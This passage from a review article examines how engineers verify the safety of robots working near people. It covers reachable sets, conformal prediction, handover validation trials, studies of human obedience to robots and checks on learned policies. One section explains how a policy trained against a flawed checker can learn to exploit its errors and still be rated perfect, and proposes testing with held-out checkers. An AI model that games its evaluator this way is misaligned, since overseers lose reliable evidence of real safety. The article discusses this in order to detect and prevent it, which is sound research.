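Stopping before every contact also prevents tasks that need contact, such as handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, includes handovers and makes them possible by slowing the robot to 5 mm/s before it touches anyone. At that speed, the last 10 cm of a handover would take 20 seconds.

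The method needs a state that is certainly safe. An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe when it stands still. A walking humanoid may fall over if it just stops, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that its stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. The robot must also understand its situation to decide when to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that misjudged its situation and dragged a pedestrian along the street by pulling over when it should have stayed still.

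A reachable set is also only as reliable as the measurement it starts from. If a shelf hides somebody from the camera, the software computes no set for them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that a calculated safety margin can mislead when perception is uncertain, and recommends checking the system's confidence against its observed accuracy.

Finally, the guarantee covers only contact. The Care-O-bot could still fail to help somebody with their medicine, and a robot that halts in a doorway because a resident is near may block their way out. People can also feel unsafe beside a robot that would stop in time, since its speed and distance affect how safe it seems.

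### Trusting predictions less when they fail

Worst-case sets are large because they include movements that hardly anybody makes. Predicted sets are smaller but can be wrong, so some researchers use predictions and limit how much the robot relies on them.

In 2018, Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed a robot that judges from a person's behaviour how far to trust its model of them. The model assumes that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. The probability of each movement is proportional to e^(−β × delay), where delay is how much the movement slows the person down and β is the robot's confidence in the model. Suppose going straight causes no delay and turning left or right causes a delay of 1. With β = 3, the robot gives going straight a probability of 91 per cent. With β = 0.3, this falls to 40 per cent, so the robot has to leave room on both sides.

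The robot updates β as it observes the person. If the person swerves around a wet patch that the robot's camera missed, the model predicts the movement badly, so β falls and the predictions spread out. The robot does not need to know why the person swerved. But β falls only after a bad prediction, so the robot may still be too confident when the person first moves unexpectedly.

### Conformal prediction

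*Conformal prediction* measures in advance how wrong a predictor tends to be and enlarges its predictions accordingly. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used it to replace the worst-case human sets in SARA shield. Their neural network takes two seconds of a person's movements, predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

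The team then ran the network on recordings held out from training (the calibration data). For each prediction, they divided the actual error by the estimated uncertainty to get a score. With n recordings and a permitted error rate ε, the method sorts the scores in ascending order and picks the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. The set for a new prediction is a ball whose radius is that score times the estimated uncertainty. For ε = 0.0001, the team needs at least 9,999 recordings, and with exactly that many, it has to use the largest score.

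The guarantee holds even for a poor network, because larger errors lead to larger balls. But it requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new case must be like another random draw from the same source as the calibration data, so that its score is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking.

The new sets had a median volume of 0.090 m³, compared with 0.686 m³ for sets based on a speed limit of 2 m/s. This makes them 7.6 times smaller by volume, with roughly half the radius. The actual joint position fell outside its set 1.6 times in 10,000, more than the intended 1 in 10,000. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, so the excess may reflect a difference in how they moved.

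Thumm and colleagues also estimated an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour for the rate of dangerous failures, in which the robot hits somebody after the check has passed. Cobot applications commonly require a rate below 10⁻⁶, though certification has other requirements that this system does not meet. For the estimate, the team took the 436 predictions that had failed and placed them at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a dangerous contact.

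This low rate depends on how long people spend in the robot's path, which was 2.3 minutes of each hour in the simulation. If a worker shared the space for 30 minutes of each hour and the risk grew in proportion, the bound would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, well above the limit. The team also removed all test movements faster than 2 m/s, to match the standard's assumption. The result therefore doesn't cover a sudden jerk of the arm, and neither does the worst-case method.

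The system includes a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. In this test it flagged only 2 of the 436 failed predictions, so nearly all the failures happened in situations that looked normal. The monitor may be more useful in a real workplace, where conditions vary more, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

### Pedestrians who never met the robot

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply a related method to a robot that moves among pedestrians. It uses a *control barrier function*, h, a number that falls below zero when the robot is in danger. Here h = d² − 1, where d is the distance to a pedestrian in metres, so the robot should stay at least 1 metre away. The controller limits how fast h may fall by requiring

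dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

At 2 metres, h is 3, and the robot and the pedestrian may approach each other at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.2 metres, the limit is 0.18 m/s. But dh/dt depends on the pedestrian's next movement, which the robot must predict. The team therefore replaces the 0 with a safety margin, λ. A margin of 1 reduces the permitted speed at 2 metres to 0.5 m/s.

*Conformal risk control* chooses λ from calibration data. It limits the average amount by which errors exceed the allowance, so large errors count for more than in conformal prediction, which limits only how often errors exceed it. The team compared a fixed margin with one that a neural network adjusts to the situation, in simulations of 100 head-on meetings and 500 crossings of a crowd.

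| | Collisions, head-on | Reached goal, head-on | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gives the best balance, but a robot that hits somebody in 3 per cent of its trips is far from safe. The team aimed for a 99 per cent probability of staying safe at each step and acknowledges that the robot fell short, partly because the network does not always choose the right margin. Even meeting that target would give weak protection, because a head-on meeting has 80 steps and, if these were independent, the robot would get through all of them safely only 45 per cent of the time.

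The program also seems not to match the proof. The theorem guarantees safety at each step with probability 1 − γ if the controller adds an extra margin of at least α/γ to λ, where α is the permitted average excess. With the team's α of 0.01, a 99 per cent guarantee needs γ = 0.01 and an extra margin of at least 1. The paper instead uses γ = 0.99, for which the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only 1 per cent, and the published algorithm uses λ without the extra margin.

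A more basic problem is that the calibration data are not exchangeable, because successive moments in an interaction depend on each other. The method allows for this by giving recent data more weight and adding a term to the bound for the remaining mismatch. Gonzales and colleagues expect this term to be small if behaviour changes gradually, but say that it is difficult to compute.

The change from their data to a real street might not be gradual. They trained the human model on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, then generated the calibration data by simulating a robot among people who moved according to that model. The calibration therefore measures how well the robot predicts simulated pedestrians whose behaviour is based only on how people move around each other. Real pedestrians may give a robot more room than they would give a person, stop to film it, or step in front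 of it to see what it does.

Suppose the robot's prediction sets contain 99 per cent of ordinary movements, but one pedestrian in ten stops to look at the robot, a reaction the model never predicts. The sets then contain only about 89 per cent of what people do, and more recordings from streets without robots would not reveal the problem. A reachable set based on walking speed would still contain all of these pedestrians, because stopping does not require them to exceed that speed.

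## How well do the human models match real people?

Few teams have compared their human models with real people. The Milan group's robot trials used virtual patients, and the Care-O-bot study based its most detailed model of a resident on one person's activity log. The most complete comparison covers a much smaller piece of behaviour, taking an object from a robot's hand.

### One handover, checked three ways

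In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues applied model checking, simulation and trials with volunteers to the same task. They call the approach corroborative because engineers check the same requirement with all three methods. If the results differ, the engineers look for the cause and correct whichever model is wrong.

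The task was the handover that Araiza-Illan and colleagues had tested in simulation. The robot, BERT 2, should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and pull are all correct. The main requirement was that at least 95 per cent of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory.

In the team's model for the PRISM model checker, the person never makes a mistake. The code includes a probability that the person gets bored or distracted, but the team set it to zero to study a typical user, who knows the robot and wants the handover to work. The team had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so it guessed that each reading is right 95 per cent of the time.

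PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 per cent. The modelled robot could read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. In the simulator, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot often dropped the object, which could not happen in the formal model. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, so drops were possible in reality but less frequent than in the simulator.

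Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each. Eight of them worked in robotics or were studying it. All received clear instructions and practised until three handovers in a row had worked. Of the 100 handovers that counted, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, misjudged the position of the person's hand three times and failed to register their pull seven times.

### Correcting the models

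The team used these failure rates to correct both the simulator and the formal model.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original formal model | 99.9995% |
| Original simulator, 100 runs | 80% |
| Volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulator, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Formal model with the measured sensor errors | 99.9995% |
| The same, with each sensor read only once | 90.0% |
| The same, with dropped objects | 88.2% |
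| The same, with a rare software crash | 88.0% |

The measured sensor errors did not change the result at first because the modelled robot could keep trying. The team had measured failures per handover, but the model applied the failure rate to each reading. When the model allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the result fell to 90 per cent.

The final PRISM figure is the product of four success rates: 0.929 for sensing the pull, 0.969 for sensing the hand, 0.98 for the grip and 0.998 for the software. Three come from the volunteers' handovers, so the result was bound to be close to 88 per cent. The team also tuned the simulator until its failures resembled those in the trials. Webster and colleagues argue that the agreement raises confidence in the result, but the agreement is weak evidence because neither corrected model predicted anything the team had not already measured.

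The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes. It exposed the dropped objects, the unlimited sensor readings and the software crash. The crash occurred in one of the 500 simulations and in none of the trials.

The paper averages the three final figures to 87.9 ± 0.1 per cent, but the ± 0.1 shows only how closely the methods agree. The volunteers' scores ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval based on the spread of these scores runs from 78 to 98 per cent. The trials therefore comfortably support the claim that the robot meets the 60 per cent requirement, but leave some doubt about whether it misses the 95 per cent one.

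### What the handover trials could not test

In all seven cases where the robot failed to register a pull, the volunteer had pulled more gently than usual. The formal model treats these failures as sensor errors, so the person in the model pulls correctly every time. In the simulator, the team lowered the weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, because it could not recover the real forces from its recordings. Someone with weak hands might pull gently every time, and the measured failure rate would be far too low for them.

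The practice sessions also kept some ordinary behaviour out of the count. If the volunteers had succeeded 88 per cent of the time from the start, about seven of the ten should have finished practising after three handovers. Only three did, which would happen by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. People who have never used the robot therefore probably succeed less often than the results suggest.

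The largest gap concerns the safety requirement that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The volunteers were ready every time, so the trials did not test this requirement or show how often the sensors wrongly report that somebody is ready. The team nevertheless set that error rate to zero in the corrected formal model, and the requirement then held with probability 1 when checked in PRISM.

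Suppose instead that people look away in one handover in ten, and the gaze sensor misses this 5 per cent of the time, which was the team's original guess. If the other two signals are right, the robot would let go in one handover in 200 while the person was looking away.

The three methods also disagreed about the opposite requirement, that the robot must hand over the object if the person *is* ready. It held in all 446 simulated cases that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulator's check counted a person as ready only when the robot's sensors reported it, so it could not detect failures caused by sensor errors. Webster and colleagues identified this problem but did not correct these other requirements.

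### Do people follow a robot that has made mistakes?

The handover model needs to represent only a few seconds of cooperation. Models of patients and residents also have to represent whether people follow a robot's instructions, which several experiments have measured.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had visitors to the Hertfordshire Robot House interact with a companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as to pour orange juice into a potted plant. Visitors who saw the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and trustworthy, but were about as likely as the others to do what it asked. Whether visitors complied depended more on the request, especially on whether they could undo its effects.

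A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor source for the obedience probability in a human model. The result also counts against using one probability for every instruction, as the Milan models do, because a patient may follow a robot down a corridor but refuse to take a pill from it. In *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, Kannan, Yu and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment with a different robot. They also found no significant difference in trust, but they had too few participants for the finding to add much evidence.

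In an emergency, people may follow a robot even more readily. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide each of 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm, and all 26 followed the robot when it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

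Only 13 people had seen the robot perform badly, so the true rate for such people could still be as low as about 80 per cent. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. The team suggests that people under time pressure may treat the robot as an authority.

A later trial supports the main finding. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had robots offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. Of the 112 people tested, some alone and some in groups, about 95 per cent followed.

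An online experiment gave very different results. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) had 480 people move through a simulated office. A robot first led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a figure-of-eight detour. An emergency followed, and they had 40 seconds to find an exit. The table shows how many went where the robot directed them.

| | After a direct route | After a detour |
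|---|---|---|
| Robot leads the way, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads the way, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robot points to the next robot, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robot points to the next robot, crowd runs the other way | 2% | 3% |

An obedience probability taken from the online experiment would be at most three-quarters, but nearly everyone followed the robot in the physical trials. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that laboratory results may not show how people react in a real emergency, and wants real-world experiments to support simulations. Results also vary between physical trials, and Wagner cites another team's evacuation experiment in which only about 12 per cent of people followed the robot.

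In the hospital models, a person errs by ignoring an instruction. These models leave out the mistake seen in Georgia Tech's dark-room test, where people obeyed a bad instruction. If a property depends on people staying out of danger when the robot is wrong, the human model must also let them follow bad instructions.

### What else the models leave out

Trust often changes with experience, but the Milan models give each person a fixed probability of obeying. In the online experiment with a crowd, 45 per cent of participants followed a robot that had made no mistake and 12 per cent followed one that had. A single probability of 28 per cent would match the average but be badly wrong for both groups. Mistakes may matter most in care settings. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (2025) describes research in which older adults trusted a robot significantly less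 after it made an error with medication, even when its manner was warm.

People also adapt to what a robot does. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players could pick a visible brick of the highest possible value. When the robot pointed to a hidden brick instead, they gave up the certain choice in about 30 per cent of cases. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two studies in which a robot urged participants to continue a tedious visual search after they asked to stop. They complied for up to 11 minutes, though less than they did with a human coach. If a robot's encouragement similarly keeps a patient walking, a fatigue model that ignores it could underestimate how tired they get.

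Robohub's *people favour expressive communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* describes an experiment with BERT 2 as a kitchen assistant. Most users preferred a version that communicated and apologised for its mistakes to one that made fewer mistakes, even though the communicative version took 50 per cent longer to complete the task. The model person in the handover study does not capture this preference, because it would respond identically to both versions.

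Having several people present can greatly change the result, as the second operator in the welding cell did. In the online evacuation, adding a crowd reduced the share of people who followed a mistake-free robot from 75 to 45 per cent when it led the way, and from 27 to 2 per cent when it only pointed. The crowd did not need to touch the robot or speak to it to have this effect. In *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, several of them from the Care-O-bot team, list further cases, such as two patients who call the robot at the same moment or give it conflicting instructions.

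Sensor error matters even when people do everything right. The robot misread a willing, trained volunteer in 10 of the 98 handovers in which it kept hold of the object. The Care-O-bot proofs assumed perfect sensors, so they don't cover equivalent errors in a house.

There is much less evidence about people with dementia and other impairments, even though care robots are partly meant for them. None of the handover volunteers had a disability that would affect the task, and most of Georgia Tech's participants were college students. In Stocker's model, Bob had dementia but could forget only certain things, such as washing his hands. He could not angrily refuse his medicine, as some patients mentioned by Cucco and colleagues do. Wagner notes that poor health can affect whether people understand a robot's directions.

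Wagner expects robots will need to communicate differently with children in an evacuation. Cucco and colleagues cite research in which some people treated robots like babies or pets. A child who does this may hug a robot that is programmed to keep its distance, and a human model based on trained adults would not include that behaviour.

Most of the models also leave out deliberate misuse. Cucco and colleagues warn that somebody could hack a robot and use it to commit a crime. People who follow a visibly faulty robot during a fire alarm might well follow a hijacked one too. The risk therefore depends on both the attacker and obedient bystanders, and a model that contains only a well-meaning user includes neither of them.

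### Is a realistic model a useful one?

Adding all these behaviours would make a human model more realistic, but realism is hard to measure, and a model with a higher realism score is not always more useful. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* for human models used as practice partners for robots. The robots learned by trial and error in simulation to drive on a motorway or take an object from a person's hand.

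The team built eight model drivers from recordings of German motorways. Three follow rules from traffic research, three are neural networks that imitate the recorded drivers, and two accelerate and steer at random. One measure of realism was the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The table shows its average over speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front and relative speed.

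| Model driver | Crash rate | KL divergence from real drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps rules | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß rules | 0% | 0.29 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Simple neural network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts several options | 49% | 0.10 |
| Network with attention | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider steering | 98% | 0.06 |

By this measure, a driver who steers at random and crashes 98 per cent of the time is more realistic than any of the rule-based drivers, who almost never crash. This is possible because the measure compares each quantity separately, so a driver can have a realistic range of speeds and still hit the car in front.

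To see whether such scores predict usefulness, Jiang and colleagues trained a robot with each model and tested it with every type of model, including the type it had trained with. They then calculated how much performance an engineer would lose by choosing the model with the best realism score:

regret = (best result − result with the chosen model) / (best result − worst result).

No measure was reliable for both driving and handovers. A regret of 0 means the engineer has chosen the best practice partner, and 1 means the worst. The average KL divergence had a regret of 0.00 for driving but 1.00 for handovers. The Fréchet distance, another common measure, led to the choice of the worst partner in all 14 versions of the handover analysis.

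Robots did not always score best when they trained with the same human model used in the final test. In tests against the Intelligent Driver Model, a robot trained with that model scored 26.9, but robots trained with five of the other models scored higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners can teach a robot to cope with more situations, as long as the partners are not completely random.

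All the tests used simulated partners, so these results do not show that the robots would do better with real people. Most of the eight driver types crash often, and a robot could get a high average score partly by learning to cope with reckless drivers who are rare in reality.

A safety proof needs a human model that covers what people might do, even if the model is unrealistic. A simulated driver that acts at random is poor for practice, but a model that allows every acceleration within a wide range is an excellent basis for a proof, if the proof succeeds. A good realism score is no reason to trust a proof, because a model could reproduce 99 per cent of what people do and still omit the one sudden movement that causes a collision.

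### When is a small model enough?

Webster and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They agree that their model covers only a "tiny fragment of human behaviour", but say this is the fragment relevant to the handover. They also doubt that any PRISM model could capture the full complexity of people. A model doesn't need to represent a person's mood if mood doesn't affect the property being checked.

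The reply succeeds if the model includes every way a person can affect the property and lets each vary as much as it does in real life. Reachable sets nearly meet this condition for collisions, because mood, age and intentions don't matter unless they make the person move faster than the model's speed limit.

The handover model meets only half of this condition. It includes gaze, pull, hand position and attention, which are probably the right things to represent, but it fixes all four at their ideal values. A bored person affects the result only through these four things, so the team could cover such a person by letting the values vary, without a theory of boredom.

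A small model is much harder to defend for a property such as "the resident takes the 5 p.m. medicine", because the result depends on whether the resident hears the reminder, understands it, trusts the robot and remembers what to do, all of which can change from day to day.

Engineers can also test whether an omission matters by adding the missing behaviour as a free choice at every step and running the check again. If the property still holds, then by the inclusion rule it holds however often people behave that way, so the engineers need no data. If the property fails, they have to restrict the behaviour, and they need evidence for the restriction. In the welding cell, this test would have meant adding a second person who could walk anywhere.

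### What should a validation study report?

For a model without probabilities, the most important figure is how often real people do something that the model rules out. Researchers can estimate this by recording people with the robot and checking whether the model can reproduce each recording. If it reproduces the recordings of 300 different people, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of similar people would do something outside the model in a session of that kind. Ten volunteers are far too few, because a habit that one person in twenty has would be absent from a group of ten about 60 per cent of the time.

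A model's probabilities should be tested on people whose data were not used to set them. The handover results allow a simple test of this kind. The first five volunteers succeeded in 43 of 50 handovers, so a model based on them would have predicted 86 per cent for the other five, who achieved 90 per cent. Unlike the published agreement to within 0.2 points, this comparison tests a real prediction, and a gap of four points is unremarkable with so few people.

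The study should describe who took part, how they were recruited and how much they practised, and give results for each person, including first attempts. For every type of error, it should report how many chances it had to occur. Finding no false signals in 300 attempts by people who were not ready would be useful evidence, but without that count, the same finding could mean that nobody was ever unready. The study should test people with the robot and controller that will be used, in conditions as close as possible to the real ones, because the evacuation results differed so much between tests on a screen and tests in a smoky corridor.

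It would also help if studies reported how far people could depart from the model before the conclusion changed. In the handover study, the grip, the hand sensor and the software together succeed about 94.8 per cent of the time. The robot would narrowly miss the 95 per cent target even if it registered every pull, but it would meet the 60 per cent target if it registered at least 63 per cent of them. A care home considering such a robot could measure how often it registers residents' pulls and compare the result with the 63 per cent threshold.

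## Do these methods carry over to robots run by learned AI models?

The Care-O-bot chose its tasks using 31 readable rules, and Dixon and colleagues explained its four failed properties by reading them. As of 2026, robots increasingly rely on large neural networks instead. A language model may turn a request such as "clear the table" into a list of steps, or a *vision-language-action policy* may turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. OpenVLA, one such policy released in 2024, has about seven billion numerical parameters, none of which corresponds to a rule that an engineer could copy into a model checker.

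In Wing's formula, E, M ⊨ P, the robot M used to be the easier part to describe because engineers had designed it. With a learned policy, M is hard to describe too, and the human model inside E is no easier to get right.

Companies have begun to sell such robots for the home. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes Neo, a soft-bodied, slow-moving humanoid from 1X that can unload a dishwasher or water plants but "still needs help". As of April, 1X planned to start shipping it to American households in 2026 (eWeek, *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 2026). A buyer's house may contain children, guests and pets, and it won't have the Robot House's 59 sensors. Learned models have also reached factories (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*).

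Engineers can still check the plan a language model proposes, put a monitor or filter around a learned policy, or try to prove properties of the policy itself.

### Checking a plan

A plan is the easiest of these to verify because it is short and people can read it. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines the language model GPT-4 with the model checker PRISM to check everyday plans. The user describes a task in ordinary English. GPT-4 proposes a plan, extracts the rules the plan must follow, and translates them into temporal logic and then back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right, and PRISM checks the plan against them. If the plan breaks any, PRISM reports which ones and GPT-4 tries again, with up to three attempts in all.

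One of their test tasks is a version of an old river-crossing puzzle. A family counsellor has to escort three relatives, A, B and C, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. B is in conflict with both A and C, so the counsellor must not leave B alone with either. The counsellor can solve this by taking B first, then taking A and bringing B back, then taking C, and finally returning for B. One participant said they had never thought of bringing somebody back.

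Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions, each on two of three tasks. They rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone for the quality of its output (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not significantly higher for ease of use. When they could not correct the extracted rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. These results reflect people's opinions of the system, and Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the final plans were correct, so the study is better evidence that people want this kind of check than that it works.

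The translation into logic is a weak point. The published template for "a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m." seems to be meant as

G ((Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → F dinner party).

A plan with the party on Thursday satisfies this, because F sets no deadline. As printed, the formula is even weaker, because the G covers only the condition. The rule then applies only if it is *always* 6 p.m. on Wednesday, which is never true, so every plan satisfies it. The user probably wouldn't notice, because the screen shows an English version, and a language model could easily turn the faulty formula back into the sentence the user had in mind. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4, but a user who sees only the English can't detect those that remain.

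VeriPlan also lets users relax a rule with a slider. One participant set the slider to 70 per cent for the rule against relatives walking unescorted. The system samples which rules to check and is less likely to pick relaxed ones, so a plan labelled "valid" may have been checked against only some of the rules.

The relatives in the puzzle do only what the plan says. If A may walk across alone, every plan can fail. The counsellor must take B first, since B cannot stay behind with A or C, and must then leave B alone to fetch the next person. During that walk, A can enter the counselling room where B is waiting. Checking a fixed plan covers only one run, like the replayed log in the Care-O-bot study. To cover people who depart from the plan, engineers would have to add a human model and let the robot's plan branch.

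The rules can also be translated correctly and still fail to capture what the user wants. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, give the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medicine, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. The robot meets the patient in the corridor but continues to the room as instructed, then has to come back. A checker would approve this because the robot followed every step. Li and Porfirio's interface removes steps that the goal already implies and asks the user which of the remaining steps matter.

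### What does a verdict on a learned policy mean?

When a policy produces movements directly, there is no short plan to inspect. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging such policies, which they call verifiers. The term is broader here than in the earlier sections, since most of these verifiers return a score rather than a proof. The survey groups them by who or what supplies the judgement.

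| Judge | What a good score asserts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | the robot did what people wanted | slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent |
| A written rule or proof | the behaviour meets a stated criterion | the criterion, sensor data or model of motion may be wrong |
| A separately trained model | the behaviour looks like success to that model | may fail on unfamiliar situations |
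| The robot's own model | the behaviour looks familiar or certain to the robot | a familiar-looking failure can score well |

Verdicts towards the bottom of the table generally take less time and fewer resources to produce, but they are weaker evidence about the task. For example, the robot's own uncertainty takes almost no computation, but it describes the policy and provides little direct evidence of whether the cup is on the table.

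A success score also can't replace a safety check. Wan and colleagues found that, in the benchmarks that measure both task success and safety, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. AI models used to judge success also make mistakes. In one benchmark, some of the most advanced multimodal models accepted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

Formal checks differ in how much of a robot's behaviour they cover. SafeManip checks temporal-logic properties on recorded simulations of learned policies, so each result covers one run. It reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator, and the same check on a real robot would need a perception system to estimate them. Reachable-set filters such as SARA shield check each movement before the robot makes it. A control barrier function, the method Gonzales and colleagues used among pedestrians, can in principle cover every run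 that the model of motion allows.

The proof is not guaranteed to hold when engineers approximate the barrier function with a neural network. Wan and colleagues describe a filter by Oswin So and colleagues, which comes with a theorem about the exact function. The experiments used a network trained to approximate that function, without verifying that the network still met the theorem's conditions. Later work by another team extends the theorem to approximations that are close enough and offers ways to test whether a given approximation qualifies.

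A filter checks only the robot's movement, so it works with a policy of any size. But a filter that limits contact won't stop a robot from giving a resident the wrong pills if the robot moves slowly and gently.

### Proving something about the network itself

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs. They proved, for instance, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, one of the networks advises a strong right turn.

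Size is one obstacle to doing the same for a household robot. Another is writing down the property to be proved. This is easy for the aircraft because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, but a household robot gets millions of pixels. "If a child is near, move slowly" requires a mathematical definition of which images contain a child, and nobody has one. An engineer could use another network to detect children, but the proof would then depend on that network being right.

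### Why training against a checker weakens it

Engineers often use the same kind of score to train a policy and to judge it, so a robot can learn to exploit errors in the score. For example, a checker might wrongly give its highest score to one dangerous way of handing over a cup, out of 1,000 possible ways. A robot that picked at random would use the dangerous way about once in 1,000 handovers, but a robot trained to maximise the score could use it every time and still be rated perfect.

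Conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the calibration data. Wan and colleagues point out that training changes which cases the checker sees, so a margin calibrated on the old policy no longer gives the stated guarantee for the new one. Engineers have to recalibrate after each round of training.

One proposed test is to score the policy before and after training, both with the checker used in training and with a panel of checkers that the policy never trained against. If the score rises by 30 points on the training checker but only 6 on the panel, the panel confirms only a fifth of the gain. This helps only if the panel does not share the training checker's mistakes. According to the survey, robotics researchers had not yet run this kind of search against a learned checker, so nobody knows how quickly the scores diverge from real performance.

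### Putting assumptions about people in the open

A formal model may be worth writing even if complete verification is out of reach. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic, but argue that writing a formal model forces engineers to state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the surroundings. Other people can then see where the guarantee stops applying, and designers can plan what the robot should do when an assumption fails.

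The welding cell supports this argument. Anyone could find the assumption of a single operator in the model, and the team's test with a second operator showed what the analysis had missed because of it. A learned policy contains comparable assumptions, because its training data includes some kinds of people and not others, but they aren't written in its code. If all its training recordings show adults, engineers may not find out how the robot behaves around a toddler until one comes near it.

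Writing an assumption down does not make anyone check it, though, as the Care-O-bot papers' openly stated assumption of perfect sensors shows.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also explain why the property is hard to write when people are involved. A rehabilitation robot must keep a patient upright, but too much help reduces the benefit of the therapy. The safest way for a driverless car to join a motorway is to wait until no other car is near, but that could take a very long time on a busy road. A learned policy may handle both situations sensibly by imitating people, but engineers who want to verify it still have to define what counts as sensible behaviour.

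### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Wing and Seshia. They propose giving powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
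- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

These are the E, P and ⊨ of Wing's formula on a much larger scale. The world model for any AI system that deals with people would need to include a human model that covers conversation, trust, mistakes and deliberate misuse. The earlier sections show that even one resident and a doorbell are hard to model.

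The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. Engineers can describe a computer program exactly, but nobody can describe a human body well enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even with a perfect theory, a proof would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. The world also changes, so somebody would have to keep checking that the guarantee still applies.

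Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model does not have to predict everything. It can leave choices open, use ranges of probabilities and make cautious assumptions. The AI system can also monitor whether events match the model and switch to a simple backup when they do not.

The evidence from robots suggests that each side is right about different properties. For collisions, a cautious model of how fast people move is enough, and a robot arm can stop as a simple backup. Neither advantage carries over to a robot that advises a resident about medicine. Almost no useful property would hold if the model allowed every possible reaction from the resident, and falling silent could be dangerous if the resident has just taken a double dose.

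There has been some progress since 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. In robotics, Wan and colleagues describe filters that learn a world model from video and use it to compute which states make a failure unavoidable, so the robot can reject an action before it reaches such a state. The filter's reliability depends on the accuracy of the learned model, and a later study sets out when a guarantee proved inside such a model also holds for the real system. In the survey's section on physical constraints, the examples of robots working beside people still model only where a body can move, so they do not address the hardest part of the world model.

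### People change when the robot does

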